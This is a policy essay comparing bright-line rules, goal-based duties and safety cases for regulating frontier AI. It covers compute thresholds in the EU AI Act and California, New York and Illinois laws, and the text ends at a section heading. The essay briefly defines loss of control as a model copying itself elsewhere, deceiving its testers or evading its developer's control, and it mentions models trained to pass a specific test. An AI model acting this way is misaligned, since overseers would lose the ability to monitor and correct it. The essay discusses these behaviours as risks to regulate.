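# The Case for Bright-Line Rules in Frontier AI Oversight

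## Bright-line rules, goal-based duties and safety cases

A bright-line rule is a legal requirement specific enough that anyone can check the facts and tell, with little need for judgement, whether a firm has complied. It usually contains a number, a deadline or a named safeguard. A goal-based duty obliges a firm to reach an outcome, such as an acceptable level of risk, and leaves the firm to choose the means. Governments have long used both in fields such as nuclear power, transport and finance, and now face the same choice in overseeing the most capable AI models. A firm under a goal-based duty has to show that it has done enough. In several hazardous industries, firms do this with a safety case, a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use.

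### Frontier models and the harms at issue

A frontier model is a general-purpose AI model among the most capable of its time. In *Regulating the AI Frontier* (2023), an account of workshops with academics, companies and civil society, Toner and Fist distinguished two meanings of "frontier". It can mean the moving cutting edge, or every model above some fixed level of danger. A law based on a fixed level of danger will eventually cover models far behind the state of the art, while one that follows the cutting edge will stop covering a dangerous model once newer ones overtake it. Toner and Fist preferred the cutting edge because they thought governments most needed to see what was coming. Legislators have mostly defined frontier models by the amount of computing used to train them, which can be measured.

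The laws target a narrow range of harms. California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53) concerns "catastrophic risk". *New York Enacts RAISE Act for AI Transparency Amid Federal Preemption Debate* (2025), a comparison of the California and New York acts by the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine, puts the threshold for such risk at 50 or more deaths or $1 billion in damage. Discriminatory output, deepfakes and lost jobs mostly fall outside it. The bill-tracking service BillTrack50 summarises the dangers SB 53 addresses as weapon creation, cyberattacks and loss of control over a model.

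The weapons that come up most often are biological. The fear is that a model could give instructions for acquiring them to people who could not otherwise do so. In a cyberattack, a model might find flaws in other people's software or carry out the intrusion itself. Loss of control means a model acts against the wishes of the people running it, for instance by copying itself elsewhere or deceiving its testers. New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, covers loss of control in some detail. According to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*, a 2026 alert from the law firm Wiley, the act's catastrophic risks include a model that carries out a cyberattack with no human oversight and one that evades the control of its developer or user.

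Such events are rare or have never happened, which makes them awkward to regulate by results. A road authority can count deaths to see whether its policy works, but a regulator of frontier models has no comparable data and must judge compliance on something other than outcomes.

### From "70 miles per hour" to "drive at a reasonable speed"

The standard illustration is a speed law, which can forbid drivers to exceed 70 miles per hour on a motorway or tell them to drive at a reasonable speed. The fixed limit is far easier to apply, because drivers know before setting out what is allowed and a speed camera can settle whether an offence took place. With the reasonable-speed law, an officer or a court has to weigh the fog, the traffic and the state of the road after the event. But that law matches the danger more closely, since 65 miles per hour in thick fog may be reckless and 75 on an empty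 road at noon may not be.

Schuett, Anderljung and colleagues (2024), in *From Principles to Rules*, apply the contrast to AI, using the terms principle-based and rule-based regulation. Their example of a goal is that frontier AI systems "should be safe and secure", and their example of a rule is that a developer must evaluate a system for dangerous capabilities before releasing it. Other writers call the goal-based approach outcome-based or performance-based regulation. Legal theorists call a goal-based duty a "standard", which can be confused with the technical standards that bodies such as the International Organization for Standardization publish.

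The two approaches differ in who decides and when. The table follows Schuett and colleagues' comparison of the pure form of each.

| | Bright-line rule | Goal-based duty |
|---|---|---|
| Who decides what the firm must do | The policymakers who draft the rule | The firm, by interpreting the goal |
| When they decide it | At drafting, before anyone has to comply | When the firm interprets the goal and acts |
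| How the regulator checks compliance | By comparing the firm's conduct with the rule | By assessing whether the firm's conduct is consistent with the goal |
| How much discretion the regulator has | Usually little | Usually a great deal |

A bright-line rule still requires judgement, for example to set a threshold at 70 rather than 60. But the drafters make that judgement once, for everyone, and the officials who enforce the rule do not reopen it. Under a goal-based duty, judgement is needed again for every firm and every model. The drafters of a bright-line rule must therefore already know what conduct would reduce the risk. If they are wrong, every firm can comply fully and the harm can still occur. The drafters are then to blame, whereas a goal-based duty shifts part of the responsibility to the firm.

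Few real requirements sit at either extreme. A law on model testing might require developers to use adequate methods. It might go further and name the kinds of capability they must test for, and require outsiders to take part. Or it might prescribe the tests themselves, step by step. Each version leaves the developer less to interpret than the one before. The example rule above, that a developer must evaluate its system before release, falls somewhere in the middle, because an inspector can establish that an evaluation took place but can't tell from the rule's wording alone whether it was any good.

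A single regime can also mix the two across its requirements, as SB 53 does. According to Davis Wright Tremaine, a developer must report a critical safety incident within 15 days of discovering it, or within 24 hours if death is imminent. That is a bright-line rule, although the parties may still argue over what counts as an incident. The act also requires large developers to write, implement and publish a frontier AI framework, a document describing how the developer assesses and limits catastrophic risk. According to the bill's official digest, which the news organisation CalMatters reproduces, the developer must describe its own approach to matters such as incorporating national and international standards. Anyone can check that the framework is on the company's website, but the company largely decides what the framework commits it to.

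Schuett and colleagues considered how specific or abstract the requirements should be for nine safety practices from a 2023 British government paper. They thought duties to report information to government could already be quite specific, because officials know roughly what to ask for and companies have reasons to withhold it. They put security measures against model theft in the middle. They wanted requirements for testing dangerous capabilities and preventing misuse to stay abstract, since best practice did not yet exist. Toner and Fist had reached a similar ordering a year earlier. They judged a registry of large models ready for legislation, security requirements the next closest, and mandatory tests premature because there was no agreed set of tests. These assessments date from 2023 and 2024, and practices that were immature then may no longer be.

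Specificity also varies with the level of law. A statute can state a goal in a sentence, while a regulation under it adds detail and a technical standard adds more. In the European Union, a firm that follows a standard from an officially appointed body is presumed to have met the legal requirement, so a goal-based statute can in practice work much like a list of rules.

Requirements can also shift between rules and goals over time. American nuclear regulation began with detailed rules and moved towards goals from the 1990s, after the rules had failed to prevent the Three Mile Island accident and operators had come to find them too burdensome. Schuett and colleagues expect frontier AI regulation to move the other way, from goals to rules, as good practice becomes established. They point out one reason the nuclear history may not apply to AI. Nuclear technology began in the American military,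 so the first regulators knew more than the industry did, whereas AI companies know more than their regulators.

### What a safety case contains

The British nuclear industry formally adopted the safety case in 1965, according to *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026), an appraisal by specialists in safety engineering and law. Safety cases spread to other industries as a reaction against prescriptive rules. After a series of accidents between the 1960s and the 1980s, critics argued that a company could follow every design rule without having any reason to consider whether the whole system was safe.

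A safety case answers that question with a claim, an argument and evidence, and states the conditions under which the argument holds. In *Safety cases for frontier AI*, Buhl, Sett and colleagues (2024) sketch one for an imaginary model that anyone with a free account can use. The claim is that the chance of the model causing an event with 1,000 or more deaths is below one in ten million per year. The argument is that the model is not capable enough to cause such harm even if it tried. This argument breaks down into smaller claims that the model stays below a "red line" for each dangerous capability. The evidence includes test results, a report on how experts chose the red lines, findings from outsiders who attacked the system, and a forecast of how far users could improve the model after release. The case allows for a year of expected improvement, and the developer must write a new one if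 improvements exceed that margin.

A rule is a bright line when someone can check the fact that determines compliance. The figure of one in ten million does not work as a bright line, though it looks like one, because no inspector can observe a probability that small. Whether the developer has met it depends entirely on whether the argument is persuasive.

The argument is the part of a safety case that developers can most easily skimp on. Feakins and colleagues criticise one published template for frontier AI because it claims that a system poses no risk of a novel cyberattack and cites evidence without explaining why that evidence is enough. The argument will also have to change as models improve. Once a model is capable of serious harm, its developer can no longer argue that it lacks the ability, and must instead argue that safeguards contain it, that it reliably behaves well, or that other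 AI systems have judged it safe. Buhl and colleagues wrote in 2024 that no well-established methods yet supported such arguments.

The developer writes the safety case, a reviewer inside or outside the company examines it, and a decision-maker such as the board or a regulator acts on it. In nuclear power, petrochemicals and rail, some regulators must approve a safety case before they license a facility or an operator. The system is presumed unsafe until the developer shows otherwise, but the regulator's staff must still check that the smaller claims together establish the main one, that the evidence supports each of them, and that the stated conditions are realistic. They should also repeat some of the tests themselves. This requires people who understand frontier models, access to the model, and legal power to demand information. Buhl and colleagues add secure storage for commercial secrets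 and some check on the reviewers, such as an appeals process.

Safety engineers would add that work on a safety case should begin long before the decision to release. Feakins and colleagues write that an aircraft is safe to fly because of engineering choices made throughout its development, and that test flights without a crash are only part of the evidence. They find that safety cases for frontier AI have so far focused on the moment of release. They warn of "paper safety", safety engineers' term for a safety case that merely confirms what the company had already decided.

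### Why many researchers favour safety cases for frontier AI

Interest in safety cases has grown quickly since 2024. Anthropic and Google DeepMind both refer to them in their safety frameworks, and the UK AI Security Institute, a government research body, is researching them. The main reason is that nobody is confident which specific measures make a frontier model safe, so a fixed list might lock in poor ones. Rules are also slow to amend, while the technology changes quickly. Developers know far more about their models than officials do, and a safety case requires them to use that knowledge and state assumptions that would otherwise stay hidden. The expense seems bearable because only a handful of rich companies build frontier models. Buhl and colleagues conclude that industry conditions favour safety cases for deciding whether a release poses unacceptable risk, with specific rules as a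 complement where the risks are better understood. Schuett and colleagues also recommend starting with broad principles and close oversight, based on seven stated assumptions about developers, regulators and the state of the science.

These arguments rest on the character of the industry. Buhl and colleagues acknowledge that there is little evidence that safety cases reduce accidents, although most practitioners believe they work. The two papers are also not independent of each other, since they share three authors from the Centre for the Governance of AI, a research organisation. Buhl and colleagues suggest that regulators could use safety cases to discover good practice and then turn it into rules for later models of similar capability. Feakins and colleagues object to a similar proposal for turning safety cases into fixed standards, because they think the method depends on flexible arguments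 fitted to a particular system.

### The claims for bright-line rules

Supporters of bright-line rules argue that they are easier to enforce and audit, leave officials less discretion and so less room for favouritism or pressure, and are harder to evade with a persuasive document. They also argue that such rules make the requirements clear to small developers, who lack the resources for a long negotiation with a regulator. Buhl and colleagues grant that rules bring more consistent enforcement and more legal certainty, but they leave open whether rules or safety cases are easier to game, since rules have loopholes and reviewers may approve a weak safety case.

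The two objections to the four claims are that rules go out of date as the technology changes and that regulators lack the technical skill to write good ones. Governments and industries have tried both approaches in AI law, information security, banking, engineering and building safety, and their experience can be used to test the claims and the objections.

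## The argument for bright-line rules, claim by claim

Each of the four claims for bright-line rules has premises that may hold in some industries but not others. The claim about enforcement is the easiest to state exactly because it is a comparison of costs.

### Enforcement cost

In *Rules Versus Standards*, the legal economist Kaplow (1992) distinguished rules from goal-based duties by whether the law gets its content before or after people act. Either way, someone has to work out what good conduct is. The drafters of a rule do that work once. Under a goal-based duty, each firm does it when deciding how to act, and the regulator does it again when judging the firm. A goal-based duty therefore takes less work to write than a rule but more to apply.

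A rule therefore pays for itself if people apply it often enough. Let D be the extra cost of drafting the rule, s the saving each time someone applies it, and n the number of applications. The rule is cheaper overall when

n > D / s

As an invented example, suppose a detailed rule on model testing costs a government $6 million to write, while a one-sentence duty to "test adequately" costs $1 million. Checking one model against the rule costs the developer and the regulator $50,000 between them, while settling whether its tests were adequate costs $300,000. Each application of the rule then saves $250,000, so 20 applications make up for the extra $5 million in drafting costs.

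The obvious objection is that frontier AI has very few regulated firms, whereas a speed limit applies to millions of drivers every day. If there are eight frontier developers and the regulator judges each of them once, the rule in the example saves $2 million, which is less than the $5 million spent on drafting it.

The reply is that the formula counts applications, and one firm can generate many. Each release and each audit requires a decision on whether the developer has complied. If eight developers each release three models and undergo two audits a year, they produce 40 applications a year, so the rule breaks even after six months. The true count may be higher, because Kaplow also includes what it costs people bound by a law to work out what it requires, and a developer's staff will do that many times before a release.

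However, all these applications have to happen before the rule goes out of date. If the drafters in the example must replace it after four months, they get only about 13 applications from it and lose money. Revising a rule usually costs less than writing the first version, and a $2 million revision would need only eight applications to pay for itself. Obsolescence therefore reduces n in Kaplow's comparison, which can cancel the advantage of frequent releases.

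Low enforcement costs are also worth little if the rule checks the wrong thing. Suppose the rule lets through a dangerous model slightly more often than a careful reviewer would. An extra one-in-a-million chance of a $250 billion disaster has an expected cost of $250,000, which wipes out the whole saving per application in the example. The same calculation counts against goal-based duties if reviewers miss more dangerous models than the rule does. For catastrophic risks, then, the cost of enforcement matters much less than which approach catches more of the danger, so the first claim for bright-line rules can be entirely correct without settling the choice.

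Kaplow argued that whether a law is simple or complex is separate from whether its content is set before people act or by a court afterwards. A speed limit could vary with fog and traffic, for example, and a court could apply a "reasonable speed" standard crudely. In his view, critics who say rules fit the danger badly, covering too much in some cases and too little in others, confuse these two questions. Drafters can improve a rule's fit by adding conditions and exceptions, though each one makes the rule harder to write and read. Kaplow also pointed to a benefit beyond the savings, which is that people are more likely to follow the law when they can easily find out what it requires.

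### Discretion and political favouritism

The second claim is that bright-line rules leave officials less room to favour some firms over others. It assumes that officials with wide discretion will sometimes reward allies or yield to pressure, and that outsiders can spot a departure from a clear rule more easily than a biased judgement. The legal scholar Sunstein (1995) wrote in *Problems with Rules* that one virtue of rules is that they make officials ignore many features of a case, including who the parties are.

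This worry became concrete for frontier AI in June 2026. *The Path for Federal Frontier AI Governance*, by the US advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI), reports that the Trump administration effectively curbed the release of Anthropic's Mythos-class models that month and asked OpenAI to hold back GPT-5.6 for a time. ARI called the result a de facto licensing scheme. The administration may have had good reasons in both cases, and ARI did not accuse it of favouring either company. But when a licensing scheme exists only in practice, outsiders have no legal test for comparing how two companies were treated.

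Developers have noticed the problem too. In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, a June 2026 essay, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued that the government should be able to block a dangerous release. He also argued that the law should limit this power to four named risks and include protections "against political favoritism or arbitrary decisions".

A bright-line rule provides some protection against favouritism, but officials still choose whom to inspect, excuse and fine. A clear reporting deadline doesn't stop a regulator from punishing only one of five companies that miss it, but it makes the favouritism easier to prove because a journalist or a court can list the other four. That helps only if the facts are public or a court can obtain them.

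Drafters can also show favouritism earlier, by choosing a threshold that catches one company and spares its rival. The usual remedy for a badly fitting rule is to soften it, which weakens the protection against favouritism. Sunstein recommended "legitimate rule revision", in which officials and citizens may soften a rule's hard edges, but they could use that power to help a friend. A regulator can limit the danger by publishing each exemption with its reasons. Still, the more exemptions a rule needs, the weaker this claim becomes.

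### Persuasive documents

The third claim is that a bright-line rule is harder for a company to get around with a safety case, the argument it writes to win a regulator's approval. This claim assumes that reviewers will sometimes accept a well-made argument for an unsafe system, and that a fixed check gives the company less to argue about.

Scholars of regulation have long studied capture, in which firms come to dominate their regulators. In the classic account, a small industry with a lot at stake organises better than a large public with little at stake per person. Engstrom (2013) contrasts this with newer theories of "cognitive" capture, in which an industry gets its regulators to think the way it does.

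Wagner (2010), in *Administrative Law, Filter Failure, and Information Capture*, described information capture, in which a party gains control of a decision by supplying more information than the other participants can handle. Without changing anyone's mind, a company can send comments, studies, follow-up memoranda and petitions until the agency's staff fall behind and the company's opponents can no longer afford to take part. Wagner argued that this works even on officials determined to resist it, and that it can happen even when the company does not intend to manipulate anyone. American law encourages it by requiring agencies to consider everything they receive without requiring senders to be brief or clear.

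A safety case for a frontier model would be vulnerable to information capture because the subject is technical, the developer has money and holds most of the evidence, and few outsiders could follow the argument. But Wagner's evidence comes from the US Environmental Protection Agency's rulemaking on pollution and toxic substances. It shows companies overwhelming officials who are writing rules, so it also counts against bright-line rules.

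Supporters of rules can answer that drafting happens once and in public, whereas a regulator must review a new safety case for each model, often in private because the evidence contains trade secrets. This is only partly convincing, because the public-interest groups Wagner describes dropped out of proceedings that were open to them. Wagner's proposed reforms would do more. One would give agency staff an early period to develop a rule without lobbying or the threat of lawsuits. Another would have courts defer more to an agency when groups with different interests had participated vigorously. A third would set the dominant companies against one another, which might suit frontier AI, since rival developers know enough to expose weaknesses in each other's proposals. But they also share an interest in light regulation, so a regulator could not rely on their rivalry alone.

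The MIT safety engineer Leveson (2011) criticized safety cases more directly in *The Use of Safety Cases in Certification and Regulation*, arguing that they invite confirmation bias, the tendency to seek evidence for what one already believes. Engineers asked to argue that a system is safe will look for support and overlook signs of danger. A regulator who reads their argument may then adopt their view of the system instead of trying to prove them wrong. In a 2014 message to a mailing list for safety engineers, Leveson explained that rules avoid this because a company that must follow a specified process does not choose which information to give the regulator, so it has no opportunity to leave out the bad news.

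Other engineers on the list disagreed. Ladkin (2014), in the thread *The Next Accident Awaits*, asked why, if confirmation bias is such a problem, it does not cripple civil aviation's "DERs", the engineers, often on a manufacturer's payroll, whom the US Federal Aviation Administration authorises to approve designs. Aviation is an awkward counterexample, though, because these engineers check designs against detailed federal regulations, which is close to what Leveson recommends. A message headed *Contextualizing & Confirmation Bias* (2014) allowed that Leveson might be right about the American oil industry but disputed that the cause should be called "confirmation bias". It also pointed out that a system can be safe even when the argument for its safety is badly flawed. A regulator who rejects every weak safety case will therefore sometimes block a safe system.

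In a 2020 reply to the critics, Habli, Alexander and Hawkins rejected some of the objections as resting on false premises, such as the belief that engineers write safety cases only at the end of development. But they accepted that confirmation bias is a credible risk. This concession gives the third claim some support by establishing a plausible mechanism, but it does not establish how often reviewers are misled.

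The second premise, that a fixed check leaves less to argue about, is truer of some checks than others. A rule that has an inspector count the people with access to a model's weights leaves little room for selective evidence, but a rule that only requires the developer to evaluate a model leaves a lot, because the developer decides how thorough to be. Drafters can limit that discretion by specifying the test, who runs it and the pass mark, but the developer may then train the model to pass that particular test.

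Rules also produce paperwork. The MIT Energy Initiative's *Risk management in the oil and gas industry* describes a "Paperwork Culture" in which employees write elaborate arguments that a system is safe but do little to make it safe. Schuett and colleagues warn that rules can produce a similar box-ticking attitude, in which staff complete each required step and stop thinking about the danger. A company can mislead a regulator who relies on safety arguments or one who relies on rules, but a rule at least specifies which facts the company would have to falsify.

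### Small developers

The fourth claim is that bright-line rules help small developers know what the law requires of them. The claim is strongest for rules that decide who the law covers. A start-up that reads a numerical threshold can often work out in an afternoon that the law does not apply to it. If the law instead covers any model that "may pose a serious risk", the same start-up has to pay a lawyer to learn that it is probably exempt. The benefit depends on the threshold using something the developer already knows about its model.

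The claim is weaker for small developers inside the boundary. Detailed rules let them know in advance what the law requires, but they have to pay to understand those rules. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that understanding a 400-page rulebook costs $200,000 whatever the size of the company. That is 2% of annual revenue for a company that earns $10 million and 0.002% for one that earns $10 billion. A goal-based duty is quick to read, but a small company must then guess what the regulator will accept, and it cannot easily afford a dispute if it guesses wrong. A large company with the money for a dispute may use it to influence how the regulator treats everyone else.

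Short rules with a clear exemption therefore help small developers the most, and a long rulebook without an exemption may hurt them more than a vague duty would. Large developers know this too. When Anthropic published its proposals in June 2026, Axios' *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* predicted accusations that the company wanted strict rules to lock in its own dominance.

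### The case for starting with goals

The main alternative comes from Schuett and colleagues, who would start with broad goals and close oversight and add rules later. They also want governments to build up regulators' capacity urgently, and they accept that some requirements could be rules from the start. They therefore disagree with supporters of bright-line rules largely about when to introduce rules.

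The case for starting with goal-based duties and adding specific rules later is strong. If an early rule makes a useless measure compulsory, developers will assign scarce safety staff to it, and a company that has done everything the rule requires can refuse to do more. Under a goal-based duty, a developer that discovers a new danger has to deal with it even if the drafters didn't foresee it. The regulator can also watch several companies try different solutions to the same problem and base later rules on what worked. Vague duties are a burden, but mostly for a few companies that can bear it.

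Amodei gives similar reasons for Anthropic's earlier policy. In 2023 and 2024, the company expected that AI might one day help people make biological weapons or might act dangerously on its own, but it did not know what form these dangers would take or how best to test for them. Amodei cites the argument, associated with the economist Friedrich Hayek, that regulators often lack the information to make complicated trade-offs well. He also cites the Collingridge dilemma, which holds that a technology's effects are hard to foresee until it is too late to manage them easily. An early law might have created pointless work and missed the most serious risks.

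Anthropic therefore supported transparency alone. Developers would disclose their safety procedures and tests and report serious incidents. Lawmakers would later use this evidence to write targeted rules. The company backed California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act in 2025 and a similar Illinois law, SB 315, in early 2026. Politics also played a part. Amodei writes that few policymakers or companies at the time would accept anything beyond a hands-off approach, and that transparency felt like all that was possible.

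### Why Anthropic and ARI now want binding law

By June 2026 Amodei had concluded that the dangers had arrived. The main evidence was Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview, whose abilities showed that frontier models pose real risks to cybersecurity. Amodei thought biological risks might soon follow, and perhaps serious risks from AI acting autonomously not long after. The essay calls for "more serious and binding regulation" patterned on the Federal Aviation Administration's, including outside testing before release.

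Binding regulation need not consist of bright-line rules. In Amodei's proposal, the duty to undergo testing starts at a fixed threshold, but the government may block a model only if it presents "unacceptable risks", which is a matter of judgment. Amodei's change of mind is evidence that voluntary measures and disclosure no longer suffice, but weaker evidence that lawmakers should specify the safeguards in advance. Anthropic would also be regulated, so it has a stake in what the law says.

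The essay does expose a weakness in the plan to begin with goals and add rules later. Amodei notes that Congress can take several years to act and worries that the first policy responses are already at least a year behind the technology. If a legislature needs three years to pass a rule and a danger becomes clear one year before it causes harm, a government that waits for clarity will be two years late. Lawmakers can shorten the delay if, before they know exactly which rules will be needed, they give a regulator the power to write them. Amodei still advises waiting until the danger is clearer before adopting harsher measures, which might become necessary if AI comes to resemble nuclear material more than aircraft.

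ARI goes further and calls for a "rules-based and enforceable" federal framework. It would give government final authority over safety standards, with developers contributing expertise, and require models to pass an evaluation before release. Independent reviewers would check compliance. Government would have to do this work at first, because there is no private market for it yet. If a developer broke clear standards or its model posed a substantial risk to public safety, officials would follow a defined procedure to restrict or halt deployment. Federal law would displace state law only narrowly, and only if it met all these conditions. ARI argues that principles are necessary but "seldom make for useful legislative text" on their own.

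Even so, several of ARI's conditions contain goals. Developers must install "adequate" safeguards, and officials may act against "substantial" risks. ARI mostly uses "rules-based" to mean that published law should determine what happens, rather than a company's own policy or an official's wishes. Supporters of bright-line rules share that aim, but they would also have to persuade lawmakers to replace words such as "adequate" with numbers and named safeguards.

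### The seven assumptions in late 2026

Schuett and colleagues concede that "a more rules-heavy approach might be preferable" if others contest their seven assumptions. Events since they published in 2024 have affected those assumptions unevenly.

They assumed that the risks of frontier AI are poorly understood and changing quickly. The risks are still changing quickly, but the danger of cyberattacks is now much better established, and Amodei can list four areas that tests should cover. Loss of control is less well understood. The assumption has weakened most for the risks where lawmakers are most likely to want rules first.

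The assumption that many safety practices are immature is still partly true, since some measures have developed much further than others. ARI's remark about the lack of a market for independent review suggests that the practice of checking developers is also new. It is hard to defend a general preference for either goals or rules based on how mature these practices are.

Schuett and colleagues also assumed that developers are best placed to invent new safety practices. ARI wants to take control of the standards away from developers, but it agrees that they have the deepest technical expertise. However, being able to invent safeguards does not qualify a company to decide when it has installed enough. A rule can also set a minimum and leave developers free to exceed it.

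The assumption that developers' incentives differ from the public interest looks stronger than it did in 2024. According to ARI, each of the three leading developers has retreated from its own safety commitments or found ways around them over the past two years. ARI is campaigning for tighter regulation and chooses evidence that supports it, but commercial pressure makes such retreats unsurprising. Schuett and colleagues wanted close oversight because they had already allowed for poor incentives. Their plan becomes risky if governments adopt its goals but neglect the oversight.

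Schuett and colleagues assumed that large developers can handle regulatory uncertainty. That is still true when handling it means paying lawyers, but the events of June 2026 showed that uncertainty about whether the government will allow a release is harder to handle. All three leading developers have since published blueprints for federal legislation. They may want predictability, or a chance to influence the law before it is written.

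The two remaining assumptions concern regulators and are in tension with each other. Schuett and colleagues assumed that regulators have limited expertise and information, but also that they are better at assessing a company's practices than at writing detailed rules. The second assumption is plausible in many fields, since judging a piece of work is usually easier than specifying it beforehand. It remains largely untested for frontier AI in the United States because, as ARI points out, no law there yet requires a developer's safety practices to be adequate.

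Wagner and Leveson give reasons to doubt it. An official with limited expertise who assesses a safety case faces a company that knows more, has selected the evidence and can supply more of it than the official can read. That official would also struggle to write a good rule. But a government drafting a rule can borrow experts from universities and rival companies for a few months, whereas one that relies on safety cases needs equally good experts each time a developer releases a model.

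## Training-compute thresholds in the EU and the United States

The best-known bright line in AI law is the compute threshold, which brings a model under a law once its developer has used more than a fixed number of arithmetic operations to train it. The unit is the FLOP, or floating-point operation, such as one addition or multiplication. The European Union, California, New York and Illinois use compute thresholds to decide which models their frontier rules cover. Governments adopted the first compute thresholds in 2023, and AI training has changed enough since then to test whether they help small developers and how quickly they go out of date.

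### Estimating training compute

A language model learns from text split into tokens, which are words or parts of words. For each token, the computer performs about two operations per parameter (one of the learned numbers in the model) to make a prediction, and about four more to work out how to adjust the parameters. If N is the number of parameters and D the number of training tokens, the total is roughly

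C ≈ 6 × N × D

Meta's Llama 3.1 405B has 405 billion parameters, and Meta trained it on about 15.6 trillion tokens. The estimate is therefore

C ≈ 6 × (4.05 × 10^11) × (1.56 × 10^13) ≈ 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP

Epoch AI, a research group that tracks the computing behind AI models, gives the same figure, which is almost four times the EU's threshold of 10^25 and a little over a third of the 10^26 that the American states use. European law therefore presumes that the model poses "systemic risk", while the state laws do not treat it as a frontier model.

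A developer can also estimate training compute from its hardware by multiplying the number of chips by the hours they ran and the speed they achieved. Guidelines from the European Commission (2025) describe both methods. PPC Land's *EU clarifies AI model thresholds in new regulatory guidelines*, a trade-press report, reproduces two of the Commission's examples. One is a model with 3.8 billion parameters and 3.3 trillion training tokens, for which the formula gives 7.5 × 10^22 FLOP. The other took 370,000 chip-hours on Nvidia H100s and used 6.5 × 10^23 FLOP, which implies that the chips ran at about half their rated speed.

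### The thresholds as they stand

The EU's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model has "high-impact capabilities", and so poses systemic risk, if its training compute exceeds 10^25 FLOP. A developer may contest the presumption, and the European Commission may designate other models itself, according to *European Commission publishes guidelines on obligations for general purpose AI models* (2025), from the law blog Technology's Legal Edge. A much lower threshold, 10^23 FLOP, helps to identify general-purpose models. The Commission's *General FAQ* applies it to models that can generate language, images or video, and adds that it is not an absolute rule.

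The American figure comes from President Biden's executive order of October 2023, which required developers to report on models above 10^26 FLOP. President Trump revoked the order, but California's legislature had already used the figure in SB 1047, a 2024 bill that the governor vetoed, and used it again in SB 53. That act (AGORA, *California SB 53*, 2025) counts fine-tuning and reinforcement learning towards the total as well as the original training run. All developers above the threshold have some duties, and stricter ones apply to a "large frontier developer", one whose revenue, together with that of its affiliates, exceeded $500 million in the previous calendar year.

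New York's original definition was more complicated. The RAISE Act, as the New York State Senate first passed it, covered models above 10^26 FLOP only if the computing cost more than $100 million, and it had a separate category for models distilled from larger ones. Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026) reports that Governor Hochul signed it in December 2025 but complained that it imposed broad obligations "without adequate specificity". The amendments she signed on 27 March 2026 removed the cost condition and the distillation category and adopted California's definition. They also replaced a compute-based test for large developers with the $500 million revenue test, according to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act*. The amended text, the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education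 (RAISE) Act*, exempts academic research at accredited colleges and universities in the state.

Illinois followed when Governor Pritzker signed SB 315 on 6 July 2026 (Morrison Foerster, *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI*). The bill, titled the *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, has the same compute threshold and revenue tier.

| Law | Compute threshold | Stricter tier | What a developer below the threshold can conclude |
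|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | 10^25 FLOP, presumption open to challenge | None based on company size | The systemic-risk duties do not apply unless the Commission designates the model |
| California SB 53 | 10^26 FLOP | Revenue above $500 million | The frontier duties do not apply |
| New York RAISE Act, from 1 January 2027 | 10^26 FLOP | Revenue above $500 million | The frontier duties do not apply |
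| Illinois SB 315, from 1 January 2027 | 10^26 FLOP | Revenue above $500 million | The frontier duties do not apply |

### What a small developer can work out alone

Suppose a start-up trains a model with 7 billion parameters on 2 trillion tokens. The formula gives 8.4 × 10^22 FLOP, less than a thousandth of the American threshold and just under the lower European one. The founders can calculate this before training begins, since they have to choose both numbers anyway.

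They could also look at their budget. At the chip speed in the Commission's example, 10^26 FLOP takes about 57 million hours on an H100. At a rental price of $2 an hour, that costs about $114 million, compared with about $11 million for 10^25 FLOP. A company that has raised $5 million can be confident it has not crossed either line by accident.

In Europe, compute alone does not settle a larger start-up's obligations. A model with 70 billion parameters and 15 trillion training tokens uses 6.3 × 10^24 FLOP, which puts it outside the state laws. In the EU it is probably a general-purpose model, so its developer would have some basic duties. It is below the systemic-risk threshold, but the Commission could still designate it as a systemic-risk model because of its capabilities. The American threshold is close to being both sufficient and necessary for coverage, while *Legal Considerations for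 Defining “Frontier Model”*, a paper from the Institute for Law & AI, describes the European threshold as sufficient but not necessary.

Many small companies adapt someone else's model instead of training one from scratch. The California and New York definitions cover a person who has trained a frontier model and has used, or intends to use, more than the threshold amount of compute, so a start-up that spends a few thousand dollars adapting a huge model appears to fall outside them. Under the EU's guidelines, a company that modifies a model may become legally responsible as its provider if the modification uses more than a third of the original training compute, according to the law firm Slaughter and May's *Long awaited GPAI guidelines published ahead of 2 August deadline*. For Llama 3.1 405B, a third is about 1.3 × 10^25 FLOP, or roughly $14 million of rented chips on the same assumptions.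 The guidelines provide fallback figures for companies that cannot find out the original training compute.

It can be hard to determine whether a model close to the threshold has crossed it. In *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance* (2025), a paper for the Carnegie Endowment, a think tank, Dean Ball and Ketan Ramakrishnan ask whether a developer should count the computing used to generate synthetic training data, repeat work after a run crashes, or test an experimental technique that failed. They also point out that later training stages such as reinforcement learning once took about 1% of total training compute, but perhaps 10 to 20% by 2025. If a developer's initial training run uses 9 × 10^25 FLOP and later stages make up 1% of the total, the total is 9.1 × 10^25 FLOP, below the American threshold. If later stages make up 20%, the total is 1.1 × 10^26 FLOP, above the threshold.

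California's text settles that question by counting the later stages. It does not mention synthetic data, which the EU counts, so the two regulators could reach different totals for the same model. However, these disputes affect only developers within a small multiple of the threshold, who have spent tens of millions of dollars and can afford legal advice. *Draft Report of the Joint California Policy Working Group* (Arnold and Bernardo, 2025), comments submitted to California's expert group, makes the same point. A company whose compute is an order of magnitude above or below the threshold can usually tell whether the law covers it.

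Outsiders have more trouble than developers determining training compute, because many companies do not publish it. Epoch AI has to infer it from hardware, cost or test scores. When it checked its test-score method against models with known compute, the estimates were off by a factor of 2.2 on average. It estimates that Anthropic used between 5 × 10^25 and 2 × 10^26 FLOP to train Claude Opus 4, a range that straddles the American threshold. Only someone with access to a developer's records can easily check whether its training compute crossed a threshold. A regulator that relies on public information could not reliably catch a company that wrongly treated itself as exempt.

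The revenue tier is even easier for a company to apply to itself, since the company needs only last year's accounts. But revenue doesn't measure danger. A laboratory that had raised $3 billion from investors and sold nothing could train the world's most capable model and still face only the lighter duties, unless it had an affiliate with large revenues.

### How many models the thresholds catch

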